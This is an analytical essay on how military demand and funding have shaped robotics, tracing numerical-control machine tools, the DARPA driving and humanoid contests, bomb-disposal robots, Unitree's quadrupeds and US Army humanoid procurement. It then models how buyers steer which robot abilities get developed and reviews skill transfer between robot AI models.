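Noble argues that numerical control won because it served both military and managerial aims. *The Nanotechnology R(evolution)* (Tahan, 2006) summarises the three aims Noble attributes to the military: high performance, command from the top, and a preference for machinery, which can't object to orders.

Managers had their own reasons to want control over machining. General Electric's engineers began to automate machine tools soon after machinists led the biggest strike in the company's history in 1946. Record-playback let the machinist set the machine's speed, while numerical control moved that decision to an office. An engineer who had worked on both methods at General Electric told Noble this was why the company switched to numerical control. One person who saw a demonstration of record-playback asked for "something that will do what we say, not what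 we do."

The most important reply to Noble is that record-playback could not make the complex parts the Air Force wanted, and that numerical control promised larger savings on templates and other tooling. Noble concedes both points. *Numerical control* (Reintjes, 1991), a history by a former director of the MIT laboratory, gives the engineers' side.

That reply explains why the Air Force rejected record-playback for aircraft wings, but not why nobody sold the method to small workshops, which rarely needed five axes. The idea was workable, since makers of industrial robots later used a similar method, in which a worker guides an arm through a task and the robot repeats it. The lack of interest may have had more to do with money than with control of the workforce. General Electric won orders for 55 of the Air Force's 105 control systems, so it had little reason to spend time on a cheap product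 for small customers.

*Learning and path-dependence in the diffusion of innovations* (Mazzoleni, 1997) treats the spread of numerical control as a case of path dependence, in which early experience with a technology affects how it later develops. Toolmakers that learned their trade on aircraft parts would get better at making machines for those parts. On this view, American machines could have become too elaborate for small workshops even if no manager had wanted to weaken the machinists.

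According to the obituary *David F. Noble* (2011), most academic reviews of Noble's book were positive, but the labour historian David Brody called his approach dogmatic and saw a gap between what the military wanted and what companies wanted. Merritt Roe Smith, a historian of technology, admired the research but thought Noble had neglected economic explanations.

Noble's own evidence shows that managers often failed to get the control they wanted. Cutters wear down and castings vary, so factories still needed skilled workers at the machines, and those workers could slow the machines down. In the late 1970s, managers at a General Electric plant in Massachusetts often locked the controls to stop workers from changing programs. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, where a powerful union took part in decisions about new technology, workers routinely edited programs on the same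 types of machine. Military production therefore did not require managers to take control from machinists, even if the Air Force's machines made it easier.

The evidence that the Air Force changed the machines' design, price and software is much stronger than the evidence that managers' wish for control was decisive.

### Cheaper controls from Japan

Japanese toolmakers imported much of their early knowledge of numerical control from the United States, so they could benefit from the Air Force's research without having to meet its requirements. Most of them left the electronics to one supplier, Fanuc, and concentrated on the machines.

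Fanuc's early controls counted the signals they sent to a motor but did not check that it had moved the right distance, which is simpler than measuring the movement and correcting it. The company later added measurement and replaced specially wired circuits with reprogrammable microprocessors. According to Noble, Fanuc produced more numerically controlled machines for the commercial market in 1973 than all American toolmakers combined.

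Japan was the world's fourth-largest producer of machine tools in 1975 and the largest by 1982 (Chuma 2001, *Sources of Machine-tool Industry Leadership in the 1990s*). American toolmakers supplied 80% of the new machine tools bought in the United States in 1975 and 50% in 1985, and Japan supplied most of the difference. The customers included American aircraft companies, for which the Air Force had originally developed the technology.

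Small workshops took about 31 years from MIT's first demonstration of numerical control to catch up. In a 1984 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, the head of a company in the field, wrote that these shops had embraced the technology and that it worked best with an experienced machinist in charge. The journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, replied that in a 1983 survey, plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the numerically controlled equipment. But those plants also had 60% of all machine tools, so smaller plants had their proportionate share.

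Japan's toolmakers succeeded partly because of cheap controls, but they also had excellent suppliers of bearings and other precision parts, and a fast-growing car industry to sell to. Chuma reports that Mazzoleni and others blamed American toolmakers' distant relations with the companies that made their controls. By the 1990s, though, foreign toolmakers could buy the same controls as their Japanese competitors. At a Chicago trade show in 1999, 14% of machines had Fanuc controls and another 33% had controls from Fanuc's joint venture with General Electric, once the Air Force's largest supplier.

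Japan still kept its lead. Chuma attributes this largely to Japanese companies involving skilled shop-floor workers early in the design of new machines. If so, American companies that used automation to exclude machinists may have made their products worse.

Numerical control did become useful to ordinary industry. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* finds that between 1970 and 2010, labour productivity rose and production employment fell in the American industries most exposed to it. The Air Force probably made the technology available to aircraft companies years earlier than the market would have. The Air Force's complicated standards may have delayed the benefits for small workshops.

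### The DARPA driving contests

The Pentagon took a different approach to self-driving vehicles. In 2000 Congress set a goal for a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, responded by offering prizes to anyone whose vehicle could complete a difficult course without a driver or remote control.

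| Contest | Course | Finalists | Finishers | Best performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles (229 km) of desert | 15 | 0 | Carnegie Mellon University, 7.3 miles (12 km) |
| October 2005 | 132 miles (212 km) of desert | 23 | 5 | Stanford University, 6 hours 54 minutes |
| November 2007 | 60 miles (97 km) in a mock town | 11 | 6 | Carnegie Mellon University, 4 hours 10 minutes |

The best vehicle in 2004 covered about 5% of the course. Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a similar course, though one took longer than the ten hours allowed. Stanford's winning car used lasers to find smooth ground nearby, then used that data to identify similar ground farther ahead in its camera images, which allowed it to drive faster. In 2007 the vehicles also had to obey traffic rules, take turns at junctions and avoid other cars.

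DARPA specified what a vehicle had to achieve but left the design to the teams, much as the Air Force later did in its open competitions. The 2007 contest was already close to a civilian problem, since supply trucks and taxis both have to handle junctions.

Contest participants took the results into industry. In 2009 Google started a self-driving car project and hired Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and Chris Urmson, a leader of the Carnegie Mellon team. The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020, 16 years after the first contest. A laser scanner that an early entrant developed for the contests also became standard equipment on many experimental cars.

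*Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (Arkin and Sukhatme, 2015) credits the contests with major advances in civilian self-driving cars. Arkin and Sukhatme are roboticists who were arguing for continued defence funding, but their claim is supported by the fact that engineers from the winning teams moved to Google. The contests may have mattered more for bringing talented people together than for the money they provided. DARPA paid $5.5 million in prizes for the 2005 and 2007 contests, on top of grants to some teams and the cost of running the events. Waymo raised almost 3,000 times the prize total in February 2026.

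The armed forces benefited much less. They missed the 2015 target by a wide margin, partly because deserts and battlefields lack the detailed maps and well-marked roads that help driverless taxis.

### Bomb-disposal robots

Bomb-disposal robots were useful to armies almost from the start. The British Army introduced one, the Wheelbarrow, in Northern Ireland in 1972. In the 2000s American forces sent thousands of small tracked robots to Iraq and Afghanistan. Arkin and Sukhatme report that these robots mainly inspect suspicious objects and deliver explosives to destroy them, usually with a technician controlling them remotely. They are widely agreed to have saved many lives.

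Police bomb squads do much the same work, so they could use similar machines with few changes, but other civilians had little use for them. The American company iRobot developed the PackBot with DARPA's support and launched the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002. Armies bought thousands of PackBots, while households bought tens of millions of Roombas. In 2016 iRobot sold its military business to concentrate on home robots.

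Military demand was also less dependable than the robots' success suggests. The Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems, a large army modernisation programme, in 2009 and dropped a small scouting robot in 2011. In 2015, Arkin and Sukhatme wrote that small robots had still not become standard equipment, partly because the purchasing system was designed for tanks and aircraft.

### BigDog, LS3 and the 2015 Robotics Challenge

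DARPA also paid for walking robots that could cross ground wheeled vehicles could not. In 2005, Boston Dynamics unveiled BigDog, a four-legged robot that could carry equipment over rough ground and stay upright after a hard shove. Its successor, the Legged Squad Support System (LS3), was supposed to carry 400 pounds (181 kg) for 20 miles (32 km) without refuelling.

This requirement largely determined the design. Batteries could not store enough energy for such a load, so LS3 used a petrol engine to pump fluid through hydraulic joints. The US Marines tried it in Hawaii in 2014 and shelved it by the end of 2015. The engine was loud enough to give away their position, and the robot was hard to repair in the field. They also tried Spot, a smaller and quieter electric machine, but it could carry only about 40 pounds.

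The newsletter Understanding AI describes Boston Dynamics' early petrol-powered robots as too large, noisy and polluting for practical use. So the military requirement had produced a machine that suited neither the Marines nor civilians. But the company learned a lot about balance, and it began selling a later version of Spot in 2020, 15 years after BigDog.

By then the company's owners had come from private industry. Google bought it in 2013, which seemed to be part of a wider change. Tobe (2014), in *America's dominance in military robotics is starting to crumble*, wrote that the Pentagon had previously paid to solve scientific problems and then passed the technology on to companies, but was starting to rely on companies to invest in technology that the military could adapt.

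DARPA held the final of its Robotics Challenge, a contest for humanoids, in June 2015. It had started the challenge after the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, where people could not safely enter parts of the plant. In the final, robots had up to an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a car, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting through a wall and climbing stairs. Operators could help remotely, but DARPA repeatedly interrupted their connection so that the robots had to do some of the work alone.

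Three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks. The South Korean research university KAIST won in just over 44 minutes with a humanoid that could kneel and roll on wheels when it did not need to walk. A person could probably have finished in less than ten minutes. Many of the other robots fell over, and few could get up without help.

The contest produced better methods for balance and remote control, but no civilian boom like the one in self-driving cars. This weakens the idea that a contest reliably creates an industry. The driving contests came when sensors and computers were nearly good enough, and almost everyone already had a use for a car. Humanoids in 2015 still lacked capable hands, and there was no obvious customer for them.

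### From US Army research to Unitree

US Army funding contributed a good deal to the four-legged robots of the Chinese company Unitree. In the Reuters investigation *How US military funding propelled China’s robot dogs*, Martina (2026) traced the connection through research papers and interviews with three researchers and a former defence official.

Between 2010 and 2020 the Army funded a robotics alliance of universities, companies and government laboratories. Its members included MIT, the University of Pennsylvania, Boston Dynamics and General Dynamics Land Systems, which makes the Abrams tank. In 2016 researchers at Pennsylvania, including Gavin Kenneally, removed the heavy central gearboxes of earlier robots and put motors in the legs. This made it easier for a robot to sense and respond to the ground. The researchers built on DARPA-funded work at MIT. In 2019 MIT engineers combined both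 sets of ideas in the Mini Cheetah, a small robot that could do backflips.

The gears that strengthen a motor's movement also make a leg stiffer. The resistance that a spinning motor adds to a joint grows with the square of the gear ratio. Understanding AI gives a ratio of 51 to 1 for two of the motors in each of Spot's legs and 6.33 to 1 for Unitree's robots. With the same motor, the higher ratio would add about 65 times as much resistance to a sudden push:

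(51 ÷ 6.33)² = 65

Unitree uses larger motors, so the real difference is smaller. But a low gear ratio still lets a leg yield when it lands, and the simpler gears cost less.

The American researchers published their findings openly. Wang Xingxing, who founded Unitree in 2016, cited both the MIT work and the Army-funded Pennsylvania research in his master's thesis the same year. He listed defence, security, education and the home among the possible uses of his own design. Ben Katz, who helped build the Mini Cheetah, described its motor units in his own thesis. He had decided not to manufacture the units himself because he thought nobody would buy them, but within six months of the thesis he found Chinese companies selling copies online.

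Katz told Martina that the dimensions of Unitree's popular Go series matched the Mini Cheetah's almost "to the millimeter". Unitree says on its website that it developed its motors, gears and controllers independently. Joao Ramos, another former MIT researcher, thinks the company copied the Mini Cheetah's shape and design but deserves credit for turning it into a product it could mass-produce. Martina found nothing underhanded in what Unitree did.

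Wang was inspired by Boston Dynamics as well as by Army research. In 2016 he told an interviewer that the company's Marc Raibert was his idol and that its papers had helped him. The Pentagon had funded much of Boston Dynamics' work too, so Unitree drew on American military research from at least two sources.

Unitree's first products, released in 2017 and 2019, cost tens of thousands of dollars and sold mainly to research laboratories. Prices started at $2,700 for the Go1 in 2021 and $1,600 for the Go2 in 2023. In 2025 the company sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots and 5,500 humanoids. It kept prices down by using the same motor throughout the legs and making many of its own parts. Nearby suppliers, tax credits and large purchases by Chinese public institutions also helped, so market forces alone do not explain its success.

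Kenneally's company, Ghost Robotics, is an unusually close comparison because it grew out of the same Army research. Its first customer was the command that oversees the Navy SEALs, and it sells mostly to military and government buyers who need robots for harsh conditions. It has shipped about 1,000 of its Vision 60 robots, for upwards of $165,000 each. Unitree sold about 18 times as many robots in one year. Unitree's $1,600 Go2 is much less rugged, but even the company's larger B series sells for less than $100,000 in the United States.

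Unitree's robots then returned to military use. Chinese state television has shown the Go2 alongside troops and a modified B1 firing a rifle. The investigations firm Kharon found that Unitree had sold technology to universities that have supplied equipment to Chinese army units. Unitree says its products are for civilian use.

American forces also wanted Unitree's robots. In September 2023 the US Army got a waiver from rules that favour American products so that it could buy two Go2s, because it could not find enough satisfactory American ones. Later that month Marines fitted a rocket launcher to a Go1 in an exercise. The Wire China found that the Army had set aside more than $60,000 for four Unitree robots since 2023.

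These are experiments and small purchases, and neither country has deployed walking robots widely in combat. But the US government is worried enough to act. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies, and in July regulators banned imports of future foreign-made humanoids and four-legged robots.

Some of Martina's sources have a stake in the story. Kenneally competes with Unitree, and Jaret Riddick, the former official, oversaw the Army programme. Yet the researchers wanted the government to help American companies bring such work to market faster, not to keep it secret.

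### Research money and volume buyers

The table compares the cases, counting civilian use from the first public demonstration or contest, or from the start of the Army programme for Unitree.

| Machine | Main buyers in volume | Openness of the research | Time to wide civilian use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerically controlled tools | Air Force contractors, then ordinary factories | Early results open, APT restricted | About 31 years |
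| Self-driving cars | Taxi companies | Universities published much of their work, companies much less | 16 years to a public taxi service |
| Bomb-disposal robots | Armies and police | Mostly company designs | Quick for police, little use elsewhere |
| Small four-legged robots | Laboratories, hobbyists and public institutions | Open | 11 years to a $2,700 model |
| Humanoids | Researchers and companies that want publicity | Partly open | Not yet, after 11 years |

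Military purchases seem to change a machine more than military research does. The Air Force bought the first large batch of numerically controlled tools and insisted on common standards, so toolmakers designed for aircraft factories. DARPA bought no fleet of cars after its contests, and the US Army placed no large order for robots like the Mini Cheetah, so other buyers could decide what those products should cost and do. LS3 is a partial exception, since its requirements distorted the design before the Marines bought any in quantity.

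Early military buyers don't always have this effect. Tahan cites the chip maker Intel, which sold to the military at first but could follow its own engineers because private demand grew quickly. The danger is probably greatest when the military is the main customer for many years, as the Air Force was for machine tools.

Open research speeds up civilian use but has little effect on which country benefits. Japanese toolmakers and Unitree both built cheaper machines from ideas that the American military had funded. The engineers who went from DARPA's driving contests to Google stayed in the United States, where a rich company was willing to pay them for more than a decade before it could expect much revenue.

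These cases are famous, and a list of them will leave out many military projects that led nowhere. The cases also differ in more than their sponsors. Unitree and Ghost Robotics drew on the same research and sold to different customers, but Unitree also had Chinese suppliers and state support. Fanuc likewise had both civilian customers and a booming Japanese car industry. Some of the apparent effect of military buyers may therefore come from making machines in America.

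## Which robot abilities each kind of buyer pays for first

A military that is a machine's main buyer for many years can shape the machine to fit its own needs, as the US Air Force did with machine tools. Armies, arms makers and civilian companies are now all buying robots, but they want different abilities. Which abilities robots gain first will depend on what each kind of buyer pays for and how useful those abilities are to the other buyers.

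### How buyers steer research

Economists call their theory of how demand steers research "directed technical change". In this theory, companies tend to choose the research projects with the highest expected profit, which is the number of products they expect to sell multiplied by the profit on each. Early success makes further research in the same direction cheaper, because engineers can build on the tools and knowledge they already have.

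*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes how large markets and high prices both attract innovation. These two forces can conflict, because high prices tend to go with scarcity. Few robots can handle unfamiliar objects well, for example, so this ability might attract research even if its first market was small.

*Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023), which presents a later version of the theory, assumes a fixed number of scientists who can each work on either of two technologies. A simplified example shows what happens when an army enters the market. Suppose a country has 1,000 robotics engineers, who can work on helping robots cross rough ground or handle objects. An improvement in crossing rough ground adds $1,000 of profit to each of 10,000 robots, so it is worth $10 million. An improvement in handling objects adds the same profit to each of 20,000 robots, for a total of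 $20 million.

Engineers in a crowded field often duplicate one another's work. If four times as many engineers therefore produce only twice as many improvements, 200 engineers will work on movement and 800 on handling. Each handling engineer produces half as many improvements as a movement engineer, but each handling improvement is worth twice as much, so nobody gains by switching.

An army then orders 10,000 rough-ground robots a year and pays enough that an improvement in movement adds $3,000 of profit per robot. This raises the value of the improvement to $40 million and reverses the split.

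| Situation | Engineers on movement | Engineers on handling |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian buyers only | 200 | 800 |
| The army starts buying | 800 | 200 |
| The army keeps buying, and experience makes movement engineers 50% more productive | 900 | 100 |
| The army stops buying, but the experience remains | 360 | 640 |

The army buys only a quarter of the robots, but 600 engineers stop working on handling when it starts buying. After it stops, handling still has 160 fewer engineers than at the start.

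Real engineers can't change specialities that easily, so the actual shift would be smaller, and probably temporary. In Acemoglu's model, research can end up entirely in one technology only if the two products are fairly close substitutes. A robot that carries ammunition can't replace one that welds, however cheap it is, so military demand is more likely to delay progress in handling than to end it.

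Acemoglu also finds that markets put too much research into products priced far above their cost. The army's $3,000 would distort research in this way unless it reflected a real benefit, such as saving soldiers' lives. His estimates come from factory automation, medicine and car engines, so they don't measure how strongly robot makers respond to armies.

### Movement, navigation and radio links

**Crossing rough ground** matters most in combat, where robots have to get through mud, craters and rubble. Robots in arms factories don't need this ability because the floors are flat. Mines, farms and building sites need it too, but most civilian robots work indoors or on pavements.

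The US Army is paying for ground robots in at least two programmes. In July 2026 it selected Caterpillar, Forterra, IDV USA and Overland AI to provide uncrewed machines that clear paths through minefields and other obstacles, according to Breaking Defense's *Army selects four companies for new autonomous breaching program* (2026). In August it chose six companies to build robots that carry supplies to the front line and bring back the wounded. According to John (2026) in *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*, an Army unit will test those robots in early 2027, before the Army decides whether to produce them. The Pentagon also planned a demonstration of ground robots for several armed services in North Dakota in October, according to Harper (2026) in *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo*.

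Some of the chosen companies come from civilian industry. Caterpillar's driverless trucks have hauled ore in mines for more than a decade, and Hendrick Motorsports, one of the six supply-robot companies, is best known for its stock-car racing team. Civilian buyers have therefore paid for part of this ability, although mining trucks drive on maintained roads and don't have to operate under enemy attack.

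**Navigating without satellite signals** is essential in combat because an enemy can jam or fake the signals. A robot can instead estimate its position by adding up its own movements, but small errors accumulate. If it overestimates every distance by 1%, its estimate will be off by 100 metres after it travels 10 kilometres in a straight line. The robot can correct the error by matching landmarks in its camera images to a stored map.

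Navigation is easier for warehouse robots. Satellite signals are poor indoors, but the robots travel short distances past fixed shelves, so the owner can map the building once. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review lists tunnels and trenches among the places where military robots can scout without satellite navigation. Shelling can destroy landmarks overnight, so armies have to pay for more advanced navigation than civilian robots already have.

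**Working when the enemy jams radio links** is the ability with the least civilian demand. A delivery robot that loses its connection can usually stop and wait for help, but a military supply robot that stops in view of enemy drones is an easy target.

Aptima, an American engineering company, is developing software that would let a humanoid free a trapped foot or recover from a slip without human instructions. The company runs thousands of simulations at once, which can give the software months of experience in about a day. In March 2026, an Aptima engineer said the software was still only at the experimental or prototype stage, according to *Army xTechHumanoid Competition Highlights Aptima’s Fully Autonomous Robot Mobility Research* (2026).

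**Coordinating many machines** is useful to every kind of buyer, because it reduces the number of people needed to supervise them:

robots per operator = 1 ÷ share of the time each robot needs attention

One person can supervise at most ten robots if each needs help 10% of the time, or 100 if each needs help 1% of the time. The practical limit is lower because several robots may need help at once. Ukraine's ground robots are far from either figure because they need a team for each mission.

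Amazon already runs about a million warehouse robots, but in buildings and on networks it controls. Armies need groups of robots that keep working after some of them lose contact or are destroyed by the enemy. A US Army contest for autonomous robots, xTechOverwatch, gave 20 companies $20,000 each and the chance to compete for up to $2 million in prototype funding, according to the Bush Combat Development Complex, the Texas test centre that hosted it. Defence Blog's *U.S. Army selects Swarmbotics AI for autonomous robot swarms* reports that Swarmbotics AI, a participant, said it planned to work with the Army's 1st Cavalry Division in 2026 on using hundreds of robots together. On a smaller scale, *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) reports that a University of Maryland team won $1.5 million in DARPA's Triage Challenge with drones and Spot robots.

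### Hands, tools and repair

**Handling objects** has a limited role in combat today, because soldiers can load a robot before it leaves and unload it when it arrives. It would matter much more if robots had to reload guns or lift wounded people. Arms factories and civilian businesses need this ability constantly.

Civilian companies are doing most of the visible work. Techstrong's *Bodies Brains LINKED* (2026) collects figures from several trials, some of them reported by the companies themselves. Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 storage boxes at a warehouse. The Figure 02 humanoid worked 1,250 hours at BMW over about ten months, or roughly four hours a day. UBTech's Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a person on selected tasks. At 40% of a person's productivity, a robot working 20 hours a day would do as much as one person in an eight-hour shift, so factories might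 find it useful long before it matched human speed.

Arms production depends on **machining, welding and assembly**, though they have almost no role on the battlefield. Most of the machines are the same ones car and aircraft makers use. The US armed forces also own arsenals and repair depots, which they call the organic industrial base. NCMS's *Joint Summit Robotics in Sustainment 9*, the programme of a September 2026 meeting about modernising those sites with robots, included a plan to brief senior leaders. The meeting is evidence of military interest in factory robots, but not of purchases.

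**Field repair** requires several of the hardest skills in robotics: finding the fault, reaching into a cramped and dirty space, and working with bolts and connectors that may be bent. Armies would value this highly for tanks and artillery. They have less reason to pay for robots that repair cheap robots, because replacing an $11,400 ground vehicle is usually simpler. Mines, wind farms and automated factories also need repairs to machines expensive enough to justify a costly repair robot. The September meeting covered military maintenance, but mainly in depots, where conditions are much easier than at the front.

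### Price and safety

**Low cost** matters to everyone, but armies and factories measure it differently. In December 2025 the Pentagon planned to buy 30,000 small attack drones at about $5,000 each in the first phase of its Drone Dominance programme, and 150,000 at about $2,300 each in the last. Neros and Perennial Autonomy scored highest in the contest for the second phase (Terrill, 2026, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*).

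A $2,300 attack drone that flies once costs $2,300 per use. A $50,000 factory arm that makes a million welds costs five cents per weld, before electricity and repairs. Armies therefore reward companies for making machines cheaply, while factories also reward them for making machines that last.

**Safety near people** matters most in homes, hospitals and shops. A factory arm can usually stop in place if someone comes too close, but a humanoid falls over if it loses power. IEEE (2025), a professional association of engineers, finds that most robot standards assume the machine is fixed or stable when still, so they don't properly cover the danger of falling.

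Combat robots must avoid injuring their own side, especially if they carry wounded soldiers, but commanders can accept risks that no hospital would. Arms factories need a level of safety between the two. Their workers are trained and can stay behind barriers, but explosives add other dangers. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review predicts that humanoids will start in structured factories, then work near trained staff, and only later move into homes and elder care.

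The ratings in this table are rough judgements of how much each kind of work needs each ability.

| Ability | Combat | Arms production | Civilian work | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing rough ground | High | Low | Medium | Army prototypes, driverless trucks in mines |
| Navigating without satellites | High | Low | Medium | Routine in mapped buildings, harder at the front |
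| Working despite jamming | High | Low | Low | Fibre-optic drones in use, humanoid software at an early stage |
| Coordinating many machines | High | Medium | High | Routine in warehouses, trials in armies |
| Handling objects | Medium | High | High | Reliable in some warehouses, slow elsewhere |
| Machining, welding and assembly | Low | High | High | Mature for repeated parts |
| Field repair | High | Medium | Medium | Mostly human work |
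| Low cost | High | Medium | High | Cheap drones, expensive humanoids |
| Safety near people | Medium | Medium | High | Standards for humanoids incomplete |

Buyers of fighting machines pay mainly for movement and autonomy, while buyers of robots for arms factories pay for manipulation, which civilian industry also needs. A state that pays for better welding and assembly robots is therefore likely to help car makers, even if it only wants more shells. Paying for robots that cross minefields may instead draw engineers away from civilian work.

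However, neither kind of military demand does much to help develop robots that can lift a frail person out of bed. Those robots need gentle hands and must be very safe. Military robots can be less safe, because an arms factory can keep people away from them and an army can accept more injuries.

### The US Army's humanoid contest

Humanoids might eventually combine movement over rough ground with capable hands, so a contest for military humanoids is a good test of which ability an army pays for. The US Army invited proposals for one such contest, xTechHumanoid, between August and October 2025. Companies could enter a complete robot or a subsystem, such as a sensor or power supply.

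In the xTechHumanoid competition, each finalist would receive $25,000, with another $75,000 each for up to two complete robots and $30,000 each for up to three subsystems (Hepburn, 2025, *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*). The prizes total $490,000, and the Army could add up to $1.25 million in later contracts. The combined $1.74 million is less than 0.2% of what the humanoid company Figure announced in September 2025 that it had raised.

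The US Army held a competition to test robots on tasks from a small unit's combat mission, such as guarding a checkpoint, crossing gaps, clearing obstacles and fighting fires (Terrill, 2026, *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*). It chose ten finalists from 103 proposals, and nine of them demonstrated their technology on 9 and 10 September 2026 at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. The Army announced five winners on 29 September.

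| Winner | Technology |
|---|---|
| IHMC, a Florida research institute | Alex, a complete humanoid with 29 joints and protection against bullets and fragments |
| ACES Group | A power system with energy storage |
| Hydroplane | A light, portable power generator |
| Ras Labs | Fingertip sensors that detect pressure, shape and slipping |
| Velocity Explorations | Software that turns a commander's intentions into actions for a robot |

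The details come from TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026) and the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). Only one winner offered a complete robot, although the rules allowed prizes for two. A sensor for robot hands won, while Aptima's software for recovering from slips reached the final but did not win, so the Army's interest in humanoids evidently extends beyond walking.

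Robert Griffin, a senior researcher at IHMC, said that each of the contest's requirements was beyond current technology. He said no robot can run at 28 miles (45 km) an hour while carrying 50 pounds (23 kg) and keep working for 24 hours. IHMC was among the winners, so he had no obvious reason to complain.

Speed may be the easiest part of that combination. According to *China is exploring humanoid robots for war* (Walia, 2026), the Chinese humanoid Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in less than nine seconds. That is faster than Usain Bolt's world record, and an average of more than 40 km an hour.

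Endurance is much harder. A humanoid that used 500 watts on average would need 12 kilowatt-hours to run for a full day. Batteries that store 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram would weigh 60 kg, more than twice the load. This helps explain why two of the five winners make power systems. The contest's organisers plan to work next on the power limits of humanoids and other robots, according to the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media (2026).

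The contest doesn't show which humanoid is best, because the finalists brought different technologies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed the tests for DARPA's Robotics Challenge, which ended in 2015. NIST's *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark* describes that challenge as the last rigorous comparison of humanoids, and The Robot Report quotes a complaint that marketing videos "have filled the gap". NIST now proposes a new set of movement and handling tests.

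China shares the US Army's interest. TechSpot cites a Reuters review of more than 100 Chinese military notices, studies, patents and other documents, which found that China was speeding up research on military humanoids and planning to use them in war.

### Shells, submarines and drones

If states wanted robots mainly to make weapons, their arms factories should be among the most automated. Artillery shell production is the easiest to automate because all shells of a given type are the same. Presses turn hot steel into hollow bodies, robot arms move the bodies between machines, and lathes cut them to size.

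The United States made about 14,000 155 mm shells a month in early 2022 and aimed to make 100,000 a month by the end of 2025. During 2025 it was making about 40,000, or about 30% of the way to the planned increase. Part of the growth was meant to come from a highly automated General Dynamics plant in Mesquite, Texas, which opened in May 2024 with a target of 30,000 shell bodies a month. By mid-2025 the plant was so far behind schedule that the Army threatened to end the contract.

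Rheinmetall opened a shell plant in Germany in August 2025 and planned to make 350,000 shells a year there from 2027 with about 500 workers, or about 700 shells per worker. But robots can't make up for missing materials, such as the explosive TNT. The United States stopped making TNT in the 1980s and didn't order a new plant until 2024.

Warship construction is harder to automate. Robots can weld long, straight seams on flat steel panels, but much of the remaining welding is in cramped spaces that differ from one part of the hull to the next. The US Navy wants two Virginia-class attack submarines a year, but its shipyards have recently delivered about 1.2. The South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai aims to use robots and other digital technology to raise productivity by 30% and cut construction time by 30% by 2030. It builds mainly commercial ships, so civilian orders would pay for much of the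 progress that naval shipyards need.

Production has grown fastest for small drones, and it relies heavily on manual labor. Russia planned to build 6,000 long-range attack drones at its Alabuga factory in Tatarstan by September 2025, but Ukrainian intelligence figures suggest the factory had already made about 8,500 a year before that deadline. The factory recruited teenage students and young women from Africa to assemble them.

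| Product | Plan | Output achieved |
|---|---|---|
| American 155 mm shells | 100,000 a month by the end of 2025 | About 40,000 a month in 2025 |
| Virginia-class submarines | 2 a year | About 1.2 a year |
| Alabuga attack drones | 6,000 by September 2025 | About 8,500 by September 2024 |

The table shows that a state in a hurry may prefer a simple design and more workers to an automated factory that takes years to get running. Even Anduril, a newcomer, said its $1 billion Ohio factory would create about 4,000 jobs. The products in the table are too different to establish that automation slows production.

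The push for robots that can do varied factory work comes mainly from car makers. According to *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout* (Pearl, 2026), Hyundai intends to use Boston Dynamics' humanoids in its own plants, and in October 2026 Boston Dynamics appointed Rohit Prasad, formerly Amazon's head scientist for AI, to lead the company as it prepares for large-scale production. If those robots learn to assemble cars, arms factories will be able to buy them too.

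### How far skills carry over

Military demand for robot movement would delay the development of robot hands less if progress in movement also helped with hands. The clearest evidence on whether it does comes from AI models that control more than one kind of robot.

Two arms with different joints need different commands to make the same movement. A model that gives the angle of each joint in a six-joint arm can't directly control an arm with seven. But if the model gives the position and direction of the gripper, each arm's own software can work out the joint angles.

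This method lets handling skills move between similar arms with little loss. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) reports that when a model trained on a six-joint arm was run on a seven-joint one, its average success rate fell only from 63.9% to 62.2%. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that learned from 6,000 demonstrations on one type of robot and only 130 on another. It could then use the second robot for jobs that nobody had demonstrated on it, such as stacking plates and collecting paper balls.

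Other tasks transfer less well. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a robot that learned to clear a table from recordings of people scored 25%, compared with 65% when it learned from its own type of robot. Training on 400 demonstrations from a different robot arm helped, but again less than demonstrations from the same type of robot.

Shared data seems most useful to a robot that has little of its own. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a dataset that combines data from 22 types of robot and covers 527 skills. A model trained on it beat the original methods in four of five cases where data was scarce, but did no better than a model for one type of robot where data was plentiful.

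Researchers are still working out how to transfer skills between robots more reliably. In *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations*, Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that training models on the path a gripper takes through space helped with this. Their methods improved real robots' progress on tasks by 28% after training in simulation. But a robot may be unable to follow a path that suits a different one. *From Video to Control* (2026) makes the similar point that instructions less tied to one body transfer more widely, but depend more on accurate vision and on what the new robot can physically do.

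These results all concern handling, so they offer little evidence about whether a better supply vehicle leads to a better robot hand. The few experiments that combine movement and handling have had mixed results. In 2024 Jonathan Yang and colleagues found that navigation data could improve the performance of arms with a camera on the wrist, perhaps because guiding a camera towards an object is similar to driving towards it. CrossFormer, also from 2024, is a single network that controls arms, wheeled robots, four-legged robots and quadcopters. It performed about as well as specialised models, but tests found no significant benefit from sharing data between such different machines.

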